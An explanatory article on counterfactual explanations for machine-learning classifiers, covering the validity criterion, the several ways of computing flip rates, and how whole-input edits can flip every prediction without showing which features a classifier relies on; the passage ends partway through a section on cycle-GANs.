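# The validity criterion for counterfactual explanations: what a changed prediction shows and what it does not

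## Counterfactual explanations and the requirement that the prediction change

A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an input to a machine-learning classifier that shows what would have had to differ for the classifier to give a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the starting point for most later work, gives the usual example. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. Much of the appeal was that the applicant learns this without seeing the bank's software. Even the small demonstration network in that paper had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would not have explained its predictions to anyone.

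A classifier is a function that takes an input (a row of figures about an applicant, a photograph, a sentence) and assigns it one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a score and convert it into a decision. The bank's classifier might give each applicant a number between 0 and 1 and approve everyone above 0.5. If every possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature (income, age and so on), the decision boundary is the set of points where the decision switches from one class to another. A counterfactual explanation is a point on the other side of that boundary from the original input. The procedure that selects one of the many such points is called the explainer, and its selection can be good or bad.

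With photographs the features are pixels, and a list of thousands of pixel changes would not help a viewer. An explainer for images therefore produces a whole edited picture, which the viewer compares with the original. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, worked with portraits of celebrities and a classifier that sorts them into smiling and not smiling. They put a watermark in the corner of every portrait and usually made it bolder on the smiling ones. For an unsmiling face, they show two kinds of counterfactual, both aimed at the class "smiling". One changes the mouth so that the person smiles, while the other leaves the face serious and only makes the watermark bolder.

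### The search for the nearest input

Call the original input $x$, the edited one $x'$, the classifier $f$, and the class that the edited input should receive (the target class) $y'$. The standard search problem is to find the nearest input, by some distance $d$, that the classifier puts in the target class:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Wachter and colleagues rewrote this as a single quantity, or loss, that ordinary training software can minimise:

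$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ stands for the classifier's score, and $y'$ for the score wanted. The first term is the squared gap between the two. It pulls the edited input towards the target. The second term is the distance from the original, and it pulls the edited input back. The weight $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between them. When $\lambda$ is small, the cheapest course is to leave the input nearly alone and miss the target, so the procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, solves again, and stops once the result is close enough. (The maximum over $\lambda$ in the formula expresses the same thing: as long as any gap remained, $\lambda$ could grow without limit, and the total with it.)

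The choice of distance can affect which features a counterfactual explanation emphasizes. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would bring a given student's prediction to the overall average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, and an exam score of 20.6. After they rescaled each feature by how much it varies in the data, the search returned 2.9 and 34.1. Changing the distance shifted the explanation from grades to the exam, even though the network and the student stayed the same. As a default, they suggested adding up the absolute differences, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of its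 typical spread). This gives less weight to a change of a given size in a feature that varies widely, and it tends to leave most of the other features unchanged.

Fixing the distance measure also does not guarantee a stable answer. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, describe a class that fills a disc. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of the centre have their nearest counterfactuals at opposite edges of the disc. Both counterfactuals are correct, but each explanation omits another counterfactual that is almost as close.

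### Why validity comes first

Validity is the requirement that the classifier's prediction change on the edited input. It corresponds to the first term of the loss, and it has priority because the applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, which an edit that leaves the refusal in place doesn't answer. Such edits, called semifactuals, are still useful for showing which changes a decision can withstand. Pascual-Triana, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic Counterfactuals (ONB-MACF)*, accordingly list a different class as their first criterion. Checking validity takes only one more run of the classifier. The share of inputs that pass is called the flip rate, though researchers count it in several ways.

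Validity is usually considered alongside four other criteria. Proximity requires the edit to be small, as measured by the explainer's chosen distance. Sparsity requires it to change few features, and Pascual-Triana and colleagues cite a recommendation of one to three. The usual measure, set out in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), is the number of features that differ, so, confusingly, a low sparsity figure means a sparse edit. Plausibility requires the result to look like real data, even when that means a longer route across the decision boundary, as Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*. Diversity applies when the explainer offers several counterfactuals for one input, and requires them to differ enough to show more than one way to change the prediction.

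Validity can identify explainers that fail badly, but it does little to separate the rest. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 explainers under identical conditions on 18 datasets. Most of those that explain one input at a time reached perfect validity on every classification dataset the paper presents, so a perfect score does not set an explainer apart from most of the others. The explainers differed in how far they moved the input, how many features they changed and how realistic the results were. By contrast, AReS, which looks for one fixed change to suit everyone, had a validity of only 0.17 on a census dataset.

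Whether validity is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change next time. For the last purpose, validity is most of what is needed. An applicant who can raise their income to £45,000, and whose bank keeps the same classifier, will get the loan, whatever else may be true of the classifier. Validity is less adequate for understanding a decision. Verma and colleagues state that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why" part of a decision, which is the part that people who use them to audit a classifier want.

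### Three questions behind one changed prediction

A valid counterfactual shows that the edit was enough to change the classifier's decision, but not which part of the edit changed it or whether the classifier generally relies on that part. An auditor who sees the prediction change is apt to assume that it answers all three questions.

A toy classifier from Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, is small enough to show the whole difference. It chooses an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity, and these are all its decisions:

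| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose a classifier predicts the cinema for a friend who likes reading on a freezing day. When both features are changed, to a friend who likes climbing and a hot day, it predicts the beach. The edit is valid because the prediction changed, but that change alone doesn't show which feature was responsible. Finding out takes two more queries, each changing one feature. A hot day with a friend who likes reading still gives the beach, while a freezing day with a friend who likes climbing still gives the cinema. The change in temperature was therefore responsible, and the change of hobby had no effect.

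For the heat, the third question also has a clear answer, since every hot day in the table leads to the beach. But suppose the day stays freezing and the friend changes from a reader to a skier. The decision changes from cinema to mountain, and because only one feature changed, that feature was responsible. On a mild day, though, the same edit leaves the decision at cinema, and on a hot day it leaves it at beach. It would therefore be wrong in two of the three kinds of weather to conclude from this one flip that the classifier predicts mountain for skiers.

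Amgoud and Cooper call these two grades of evidence weak and strong validity. Weak validity requires only that this particular edited input receive a different class. Strong validity requires that every input with the new feature values fall outside the original class. Heat is strongly valid as a reason against the cinema, and skiing is only weakly valid. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the usual explainers, which look for the closest or sparsest change, all belong to a family that guarantees only weak validity. These explainers guarantee no more because a useful explanation that holds for every input may not exist, whereas there is always some edit that changes the class of a single input.

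Conversely, a feature's absence from the edit does not prove that the classifier ignores it. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals changed race for black students but not for white students. Wachter and colleagues accept the changes for black students as evidence that the prediction depends on race. They reject the inference that the classifier ignores race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

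Their positive inference is sound. If the nearest valid input contained a change that made no difference, restoring that feature would bring the input closer to the original and keep the new decision, so the input would not be the nearest. An exact minimum under such a distance therefore contains no unnecessary changes. But Leofante and Potyka note that even explainers built on exact optimisation reach the minimum only approximately, and an edit that alters an entire photograph at once has no such guarantee.

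### What the classifier uses and what the data contain

The second and third questions are about relied-on features. A relied-on feature is a property of the input that, when changed alone or together with a few others, alters the classifier's output. It may be what the label is about, like the shape of a mouth for the label "smiling", or it may be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Shortcuts are also called spurious features or Clever Hans features, the latter after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender list cases from the literature, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and one that predicted pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. A classifier may not use a shortcut that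 is present in the data, so the dataset alone cannot show whether the classifier relies on it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier does, as opposed to what the data contain. People can easily confuse it with whether the edit makes sense to a person. Delzer and Bender call the watermark edit a "false" counterfactual because the face in it still isn't smiling. But the edit is faithful to a classifier that responds to the watermark, and that makes it useful to an auditor. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, where they distinguish counterfactual explanation from image editing. They consider a poor picture that correctly reveals the features in use more useful than a more attractive one that doesn't. They count validity as one aspect of faithfulness,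 which they call fidelity, and also ask that the classifier respond robustly to the change, so that the changed prediction reflects more than a local quirk of the function.

The opposite case, where the edit looks sensible but its faithfulness is in doubt, is harder to spot. In the celebrity portraits, blond hair correlates with being female and wearing heavy makeup. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes explainers that move a portrait across a blond-hair classifier's decision boundary along a single direction, which changes hair colour and gender together. The prediction flips, and the edited picture fairly illustrates how the blond and non-blond portraits in the collection differ. But the same edit could flip the prediction of a classifier that used only hair and of one that relied heavily on makeup, so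 the picture does not show which kind of classifier is being explained.

Image explainers are prone to this because most use a generative model, a separate network that has learned what the data look like, to make their edits realistic. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object in *Looking in the Mirror* that these explainers neglect the classifier's own feature space and decision boundary. The definition of a visual counterfactual in *FiRe* (2026) requires an edit to preserve whatever is irrelevant to the decision, so it would rule out the blond-hair edit if the classifier ignored makeup and gender. Validity doesn't test this half of the definition, and testing it would require knowing what the classifier relies on.

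Bender, Kunz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, on top of an existing image model, to tell freight cars from passenger cars, and used a public dictionary of 6,144 visual concepts to describe what it relied on. The dominant concept in the photographs was "trains", which describes the data but not how the classifier decides. They then ranked the concepts by how often an edit along one concept flipped the classifier's prediction, counting only edits in which that concept had demonstrably moved. The view down a receding railway track ranked near the top, with 40 such flips, and no one had reported this shortcut for this pair of classes. One round of retraining against it raised accuracy, averaged over the groups with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. The flips were good evidence in this case because each edit moved along one concept and the researchers had checked that the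 concept moved.

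## Computing the flip rate: target, threshold and denominator

The flip rate is a fraction, and researchers fill in both halves of it differently. Suppose an auditor runs an explainer on 200 inputs. It returns a counterfactual for 160 of them and finds nothing for the other 40. On 144 of the 160, the classifier's prediction changes. On 120 it changes to the target class, and on 96 of those the classifier gives the target class a score of at least 0.8. From this one run the auditor could report any of five flip rates:

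| What counts as a success | Successes | Divided by | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of class | 144 | 160 counterfactuals returned | 90% |
| Arrival at the target class | 120 | 160 counterfactuals returned | 75% |
| Any change of class | 144 | 200 inputs attempted | 72% |
| Arrival at the target class | 120 | 200 inputs attempted | 60% |
| Arrival at the target class with a score of 0.8 or more | 96 | 200 inputs attempted | 48% |

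Dividing 96 by 160 gives 60% again, so two papers could print the same figure after measuring different things.

A flip rate measured on a limited number of inputs also has sampling error. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 7 percentage points either way for 120 of 200. That is small compared with the 42 points between the top and bottom of the table, but the margin grows as the test set shrinks. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports flip rates of 76.67%, 80%, 83.33%, 93.33% and 100% on pairs of animal classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These rates are all multiples of 1/30, so the test sets may have had as few as 30 images. With 30 images, the margin around 76.67% is about 15 points either way.

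### Any other class or the target class

Let $f(x)$ now stand for the class that the classifier assigns, and let $N$ be the number of inputs attempted. The two ways of counting a success are

$$\text{FR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{FR}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) = y'_i\bigr]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. An input for which the explainer returned nothing contributes 0.

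With two classes, the formulas agree if the target is the opposite of the classifier's prediction. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, state that DiME, their explainer for portraits, always targets the opposite of the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. If they had used the opposite of the true label, a misclassified portrait would have started in its target class, and returning it unchanged would have counted as a success under the second formula.

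With more than two classes, the any-change and target-class formulas can give different results. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, describe "target class validity" as the percentage of counterfactuals that the classifier puts in the target class. But the equation they give is the any-change formula, which doesn't include the target class. One of their datasets has ten labels, and they draw each input's target at random from the classes other than its own. If an input of class 4 has target 7 but its counterfactual is classified as a 9, the counterfactual is valid by their equation but not by their description. As long as the target differs from the original prediction, every counterfactual that reaches it has also changed class, so the any-change rate is never lower than the target-class rate.

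Most of the image papers count a flip only when the classifier predicts the target class. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) and *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) both define the flip rate as how often the classifier gives the edited image the targeted label. *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) likewise counts a counterfactual as valid only in the requested class. Two of the explainers it compares were built for the easier task of reaching the nearest other class, so Khorram and Li rewrote both objectives to aim at a specified class, since the explainers would otherwise have been penalized for missing a target they weren't given.

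The appropriate count depends on the question. If someone asks why a scan was not classed as benign, the counterfactual must be classed as benign. One that changes the prediction from one kind of tumour to another does not answer the question. Someone who only wants to know how easily a decision changes can count any change in the predicted class.

### How firmly the prediction must change

An edited input can cross the decision boundary and stop just beyond it. If the bank's classifier approves every applicant who scores above 0.5, an edit that raises the score to 0.51 counts as a flip, and so does one that raises it to 0.99. In the example, 24 of the 120 counterfactuals that reached the target have scores below 0.8, and whether they count as successes depends on how success is defined.

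Some researchers build the stricter demand into the task. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes visual counterfactuals as images that move the classifier to the desired class "with high confidence". *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) treats changing the class and reaching a requested score as different problems. In its comparison of explainers, the user requests a particular score and the explainer has to match it. Khorram and Li's explainer, C3LT, was designed only to change the class, so the GdVAE researchers added a training term that penalises the gap between the requested and actual scores. They label the original version separately.

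A higher threshold excludes flips that a slight change to the classifier would undo. But the explainer must then push the input further from where it started, which can bring in changes that the bare flip didn't need. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 may also be hard to reach on one classifier and trivial on another, because classifiers differ in how readily they give extreme scores. In a problem with many classes, an input can land in the target class with a score well under 0.5, as long as every other class scores lower. An auditor who reports both the bare flip rate and the thresholded one doesn't have to choose between them for the reader.

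### The inputs counted and the attempts allowed

Dividing by the number of counterfactuals returned inflates the score of an explainer that often fails to return one. In the example, the explainer found nothing for 40 inputs, and leaving those out raises its score on the target class from 60% to 75%. An explainer that attempted only the easiest ten inputs could score 100%. For an applicant, getting no explanation is as much a failure as getting one that doesn't work. *CounterNet* (Guo, Nguyen and Yadav, 2023) avoids the problem by defining validity as a fraction of the input instances.

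The flip rate also depends on the number of attempts per input. DiME steers an image towards the target class with an adjustable strength. Jeanneret and colleagues try strengths of 8, 10 and 15 in turn, and record a failure only when all three fail. If each attempt succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, three attempts would succeed on $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%, of inputs. Real attempts on one input are not independent, since an image that fails once is likely to fail again, but the example shows how much retries may raise the flip rate.

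A single setting can have an even larger effect. When Jeanneret and colleagues later ran DiME with its default settings on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits at higher resolution, it flipped 41% of predictions. After they raised the weight on one term of its loss, it flipped 97% with the same dataset and classifier.

A flip rate is easier to interpret when the search budget is stated with it. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports how well classifiers resist flipping after 25 and after 100 optimisation steps, over 10,000 counterfactual images. Its score describes the classifier, and a higher value means fewer flips. At 25 steps, an ordinary classifier of perceived age scored 19.54%, and one retrained on counterfactual images scored 97.36%. A low flip rate can therefore result from a weak explainer or from a classifier that is hard to flip.

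### Averages taken over successful edits

Papers usually report the flip rate alongside other scores, such as how far the edit moved the input or how realistic the result looks, and they often compute these scores only on successful counterfactuals. In the DiME paper, Jeanneret and colleagues do this for realism, for whether the portrait still shows the same person, and for the number of facial attributes changed, following earlier studies. Hvilshøj and colleagues do it for every score except validity. The reason is that an edit that fails to change the prediction explains nothing, so it should get no credit for being small.

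Averaging distance over successful flips alone favours explainers that fail often. Inputs farther from the decision boundary need larger edits to flip, so an explainer that fails on them keeps its average low. Suppose explainer A flips 120 inputs near the boundary, moving them an average distance of 2. Explainer B flips the same 120 inputs at the same average distance, and also flips 60 inputs far from the boundary at an average distance of 5. B's average is then (120 × 2 + 60 × 5) / 180 = 3, which is 50% higher than A's, even though B matched A on every input A flipped and flipped 60 more.

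The remedy is to compare distances only on inputs for which both explainers found a counterfactual. Khorram and Li did something close to this when two of the explainers they compared sometimes failed to converge, keeping only the images for which every explainer had produced a counterfactual. That makes the comparison of distance and realism fairer, but it would be a poor basis for a flip rate because it drops the inputs on which any explainer failed from the results of all of them. A paper can use the shared inputs for the quality scores and all attempted inputs for the flip rate, as long as it gives both numbers of inputs.

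### When flip rate and COUT disagree

COUT (short for counterfactual transition), which Khorram and Li introduced, takes account of how the prediction changes on the way from the original image to the counterfactual. The procedure ranks the pixels by how much the edit changed them. It then copies them from the counterfactual into the original in $T$ steps, the most changed first, and records the classifier's scores after each step. Call the image after step $t$ $x^{(t)}$, so that $x^{(0)}$ is the original and $x^{(T)}$ the finished counterfactual, and let $f_c$ be the score for class $c$. The average score for a class along the way is the area under its curve:

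$$\text{AUPC}(c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{f_c(x^{(t)}) + f_c(x^{(t+1)})}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{COUT} = \text{AUPC}(y') - \text{AUPC}(y)$$

Here $y$ is the original class and $y'$ the target. COUT runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that a few heavily changed pixels were enough to switch the prediction to $y'$. For example, if there are two classes whose scores add up to 1, and the classifier switches abruptly from complete confidence in $y$ to complete confidence in $y'$, COUT is 0.8 when the switch comes after a tenth of the steps and −0.8 when it comes after nine tenths. Both counterfactuals are valid, and the classifier ends with the same confidence in $y'$ for both.

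Qiao and colleagues measured flip rate and COUT for three explainers on CelebA-HQ, using a classifier that sorts portraits into young and old. The explainers were their own method, CECAS, and two by Jeanneret and colleagues, DiME and ACE (2023). The last column gives the COUT values that Jeanneret and colleagues had published for the same task two years earlier.

| Explainer | Flip rate (2025) | COUT (2025) | COUT (2023) |
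|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 94.55% | −0.3339 | 0.5615 |
| ACE | 63.45% | 0.0567 | 0.3984 or 0.5303, depending on the distance used |
| CECAS | 96.15% | 0.5489 | – |

DiME has a much higher flip rate than ACE but a lower COUT in the 2025 values. If the two class scores add up to 1, DiME's COUT of −0.3339 means that the target class averaged a score of about 0.33 along the way, against 0.53 for ACE. Qiao and colleagues take the negative value to mean that the classifier is not confident in DiME's flips. That may be right, but a flip that comes late and ends in full confidence also gives a negative value, and DiME's method makes a late flip likely. Both explainers use a diffusion model, a generative network that makes images by removing noise step by step. DiME adds noise to the whole portrait and regenerates it under the classifier's guidance, so every pixel can shift a little. ACE finds the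 region that changed most and restores the original picture everywhere else. On a measure of visible difference from the original, Qiao and colleagues report 0.1689 for DiME and 0.0448 for ACE.

It is hard to treat either ranking as a fact about the explainers, because in the 2023 column DiME has the higher COUT on both this task and the smile task. The flip rates also differ between the papers. ACE had a success rate of at least 95% in the main experiments of the 2023 paper, and 63.45% in the 2025 paper. Qiao and colleagues used pretrained classifiers supplied with the earlier explainers, so differences in how each team set up and ran the explainers are the likelier cause. Still, a flip rate and a score of how the flip came about can rank explainers in opposite orders. This also happened in Bender and colleagues' 2025 tests on a blond-hair classifier, where DiME flipped 92% of predictions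 and ACE 51%. ACE scored higher, 80.4 to 64.1, on a measure meant to expose flips caused by changes too slight to mean anything.

A lower flip rate can even be deliberate. CECAS penalizes changes to features that its makers regard as spurious. As Qiao and colleagues strengthened this penalty on a smile classifier, flip rate and COUT both fell. They infer that many of the flips under a weak penalty had relied on shortcuts, which are the flips an auditor most wants to see.

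### Explainers that reach 100%

*CounterFlow* (2026), an explainer that learns a direct path from one class of images to another, reaches the requested class for 99.6% of handwritten digits. A near-perfect score is less informative when the explainer was designed around the condition being tested.

In the strictest case, the method guarantees the flip mathematically. Hvilshøj and colleagues include one such explainer, ECINN, which uses a classifier that can also run in reverse, turning its internal representation of an image back into an image. ECINN shifts the representation by an amount that provably changes the predicted class, then reverses the network to produce the new image. Measuring its flip rate therefore only tests the software for bugs, and the expected result is 100%.

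CounterNet, from Guo and colleagues, comes close to the same result by training. It is a single network for tabular data with one part that predicts and another that generates a counterfactual for each input. During training, the network feeds each generated counterfactual back through the predicting part and computes a validity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl(\hat{y}_{x_i} - \bigl(1 - \hat{y}_{x'_i}\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

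The two $\hat{y}$ terms are the scores for the original and the counterfactual. The loss is zero when they add up to 1, so an applicant who scored 0.1 should get a counterfactual that scores 0.9. One who scored 0.45 needs only 0.55, which counts as a flip but misses a threshold of 0.8. Two further losses encourage accurate predictions and small edits. Training alternates between a step that improves the predictions and a step that freezes the predictor and adjusts only the generator. Guo and colleagues show that letting the validity loss change the predictor too would make it easier to fool with tiny changes to its input.

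CounterNet had a validity of 100% on all four datasets it was tested on, which cover income, credit default, home credit lines and students dropping out of online courses. In the same comparison, the search method of Wachter and colleagues got 76% on the income data. A variant of CounterNet that trained the predictor first and the generator afterwards, instead of training them jointly, still scored 100% on three datasets and 99% on the fourth. Joint training did make the edits smaller, with an average distance of 0.196 against 0.276 on the income data and 0.132 against 0.247 on the credit data. Another variant kept the validity loss but trained for all the goals in a single step, and its validity on the income data was only 64%. CounterNet was trained for validity and achieved it on these datasets, but its design does not guarantee it.

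It makes little difference to the flip rate whether the flip was proved or trained for. In both cases, the score shows that the explainer does what it was designed to do. Guo and colleagues themselves point out that an explainer that ignored the size of the edit could return any sufficiently distant instance from the other class, and every one would be valid.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

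Every version of the flip rate described so far tests one edited input for each original, so it measures only Amgoud and Cooper's weak validity. Their strong validity requires the class to change for every input with the new feature values. Both kinds accept any change of class, as does the first of the two flip-rate formulas.

A graded score could fall between the two by measuring the share of inputs with the new values that fall outside the original class. The outing classifier from the previous section predicted the cinema for a freezing day and a friend who likes reading. All three inputs with a hot day fall outside "cinema", so heat scores 100%. Two of the three inputs with a friend who likes skiing do (the beach when it is hot, the mountain when it is freezing), so skiing scores 67%. Either change flips the prediction for the original input, so an ordinary flip rate would count them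 the same.

Heat and skiing are both what Amgoud and Cooper call sufficient reasons, which are values that are absent from the input and would change the decision if they were present. A necessary reason is a part of the input, and replacing it with anything else changes the decision. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier chooses the mountain. With the same friend, it chooses the beach on a hot day and the cinema on a freezing one, so the mild weather is a necessary reason for the mountain. The refused applicant's income of £30,000 is not a necessary reason for the refusal if the bank would also have refused them at £31,000, even though an income of £45,000 is a sufficient reason against the refusal.

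A valid counterfactual establishes a sufficient reason, but only in the weak sense. To establish a necessary reason, the auditor has to try every alternative value of the features in question while holding the others fixed. This is practical for a weather feature with three possible values, but not for the pixels of a photograph.

An input may also have no necessary reason. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can guarantee both that it always returns an answer and that its answers are necessary reasons, and they prove a similar result for strongly valid reasons made up entirely of new values. An explainer that returns only such reasons must therefore sometimes return nothing, and its score depends on whether the denominator includes those cases. In the outing classifier, seven of the nine possible inputs have a necessary reason; the exceptions are mild and freezing days for the friend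 who likes reading. An explainer that returned only necessary reasons, and found one whenever it existed, would score 100% if the denominator were the answers it gave and 78% if it were all nine inputs.

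## Edits of the whole input that change every prediction

An explainer can change the prediction on every input without revealing which features the classifier uses, by changing those features along with many irrelevant ones. A few lines of algebra show this for the simplest kind of classifier.

### Why half of all directions work

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and chooses the target class when the total is positive. In symbols, the condition is $w \cdot x + b > 0$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ the constant. Take an input outside the target class, with a score of $-m$. An edit of size $\alpha$ along a direction $v$ turns $x$ into $x + \alpha v$, and the new score is

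$$w \cdot (x + \alpha v) + b = -m + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The prediction flips exactly when $\alpha\,(w \cdot v) > m$.

Let $M$ be the largest shortfall of any input in a finite dataset. If $w \cdot v$ is positive, moving every input along the same direction $v$ with any step size $\alpha$ above $M / (w \cdot v)$ flips every prediction. The explainer reaches a flip rate of 100% with one direction and one step size, using only the fact that moving along $v$ raises the classifier's score.

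Even that knowledge is easy to get. Reversing $v$ reverses the sign of $w \cdot v$, so if a direction fails, its opposite works, unless the direction is exactly perpendicular to $w$. The chance of drawing a perpendicular direction at random is zero, so a random direction has an even chance of success. An explainer that tries both $v$ and $-v$ succeeds with practically any direction.

Any direction $v$ is the sum of a part parallel to $w$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part affects the score, but a viewer sees both, and the perpendicular part can be any size and contain anything. If $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$, the parallel part accounts for $\cos^2\theta$ of the edit's squared length. For a random direction in $d$ dimensions, that share averages $1/d$, or about 0.2% with 512 features. A typical random edit therefore has to be more than 20 times as long as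 the shortest one that would flip the prediction, yet both have the same flip rate.

### Bounded features and curved boundaries

Real features have limits, which weaken the guarantee. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and the explainer clips each one to that range. As $\alpha$ grows, every feature that $v$ raises ends at 1 and every feature that it lowers ends at 0. If $v$ changes all the features, a large enough $\alpha$ turns every input into the same input.

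That common end point may lie outside the target class even though $w \cdot v$ is positive. For example, with weights of 3, −1 and −1, a constant of −1.5, and the direction (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), $w \cdot v = 0.3$. A push from an input of all zeros ends with all three features at 1, where the score is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The score is lower at every earlier point, so the prediction never flips.

In a neural network, the effect of moving along a direction $v$ also depends on the input. The same $v$ can raise the score of one input and lower that of another. Moving an input far enough along $v$ can take it into the target class and out the other side, as would happen with the disc-shaped class that Leofante and Potyka describe. Whether one direction changes the prediction for every input in a dataset therefore has to be tested by experiment.

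In *GLOBE-CE*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) ran something close to that experiment on tabular data. Their explainer draws random directions of equal cost and keeps the one that changes the most predictions. It then scales this direction separately for each input, up to a cost of 10. Moving a continuous feature by a tenth of its range has a cost of 1, as does switching a category. The figures below are the shares of unfavourable predictions that a single direction changed.

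| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 83% | 66% | 78% |
| German Credit | 82% | 85% | 95% |
| Default Credit | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |
| HELOC (home credit) | 100% | 93% | 58% |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its two perfect scores are expected from the algebra. Its scores of 82% and 83% are also compatible with the algebra, because the size of these edits is limited and some features are categories. Ley and colleagues attribute the network's 66% on COMPAS to this limit. The boosted trees on HELOC have a more irregular boundary, and using three directions instead of one raised the share from 58% to 80%.

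### A classifier that uses only the scanner's tint

In an invented medical example, three numbers between 0 and 1 summarise each image: the size of a lesion, the strength of a colour tint left by the scanner, and the brightness. The classifier predicts "diseased" when the tint exceeds 0.5, regardless of lesion size or brightness. It might have learned this shortcut because the hospital that treated most of the sick patients had a scanner that left a strong tint.

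A healthy image has the values (0.2, 0.3, 0.2). The explainer adds (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), which gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.8). The tint is now above 0.5, so the prediction flips. The same addition flips every healthy image with a tint from 0.2 to 0.4, so the flip rate on a dataset of such images is 100%.

The classifier uses only tint, but the edit also makes the lesion much larger and the picture much brighter, so a viewer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to lesions. The squared changes are 0.36 for the lesion, 0.36 for brightness and 0.16 for tint. Tint therefore accounts for 18% of the total of 0.88, and the lesion for 41%.

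The edited image would also flip the prediction of a classifier that predicts "diseased" when the lesion size exceeds 0.5, and of another that does so when the brightness exceeds 0.5. For healthy images like this one, all three classifiers would get the same counterfactual and the same perfect flip rate. An auditor could not tell from the counterfactual or the flip rate which of the three classifiers was sound.

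The flip rate also does not distinguish an explanation in which the lesion grows from one in which it shrinks. Adding (−0.1, 0.3, −0.1) to the same healthy image gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.1). The prediction flips again, but this time the lesion shrinks and the picture darkens. The two edits are at right angles, since the products of their components (−0.06, 0.12 and −0.06) add up to zero, and the only change they share is a rise in tint.

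### Returning a typical member of the target class

The crudest explainer of this kind stores one typical diseased image and returns it for every healthy image. If the classifier recognises the stored image as diseased, the flip rate is 100%. Bender and colleagues (2026) point out that this prototype also scores perfectly on their stricter flip rate, which counts a flip only if a second, separately trained classifier agrees. This is expected, because any competent classifier should recognise a typical member of a class.

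If every input is replaced with the same image of a sick patient, the classifier gives the same answer each time, so a thousand successes show only that it can recognise that one patient. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced an explainer called StylEx, adds that an arbitrary picture of a dog is a poor counterfactual for a picture of a cat, because it usually changes every feature and so cannot show which ones the classifier depends on.

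A viewer would notice at once if the counterfactual showed a different patient. It is harder to notice that the explainer has changed everything associated with the disease when the patient stays the same.

### Translating one class into another

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other. A cycle-GAN has two such pairs. One generator, $A$, turns healthy scans into diseased ones, and the other, $B$, turns diseased scans into healthy ones. The discriminators push each output to look like a real scan of its new class. A further loss requires that a scan come back unchanged after passing through both generators:

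$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert B(A(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\lVert A(B(u)) - u \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is a healthy scan, $u$ is a diseased one, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. This loss encourages the generators to preserve the patient's anatomy and removes the need for scans of the same patient in both states.

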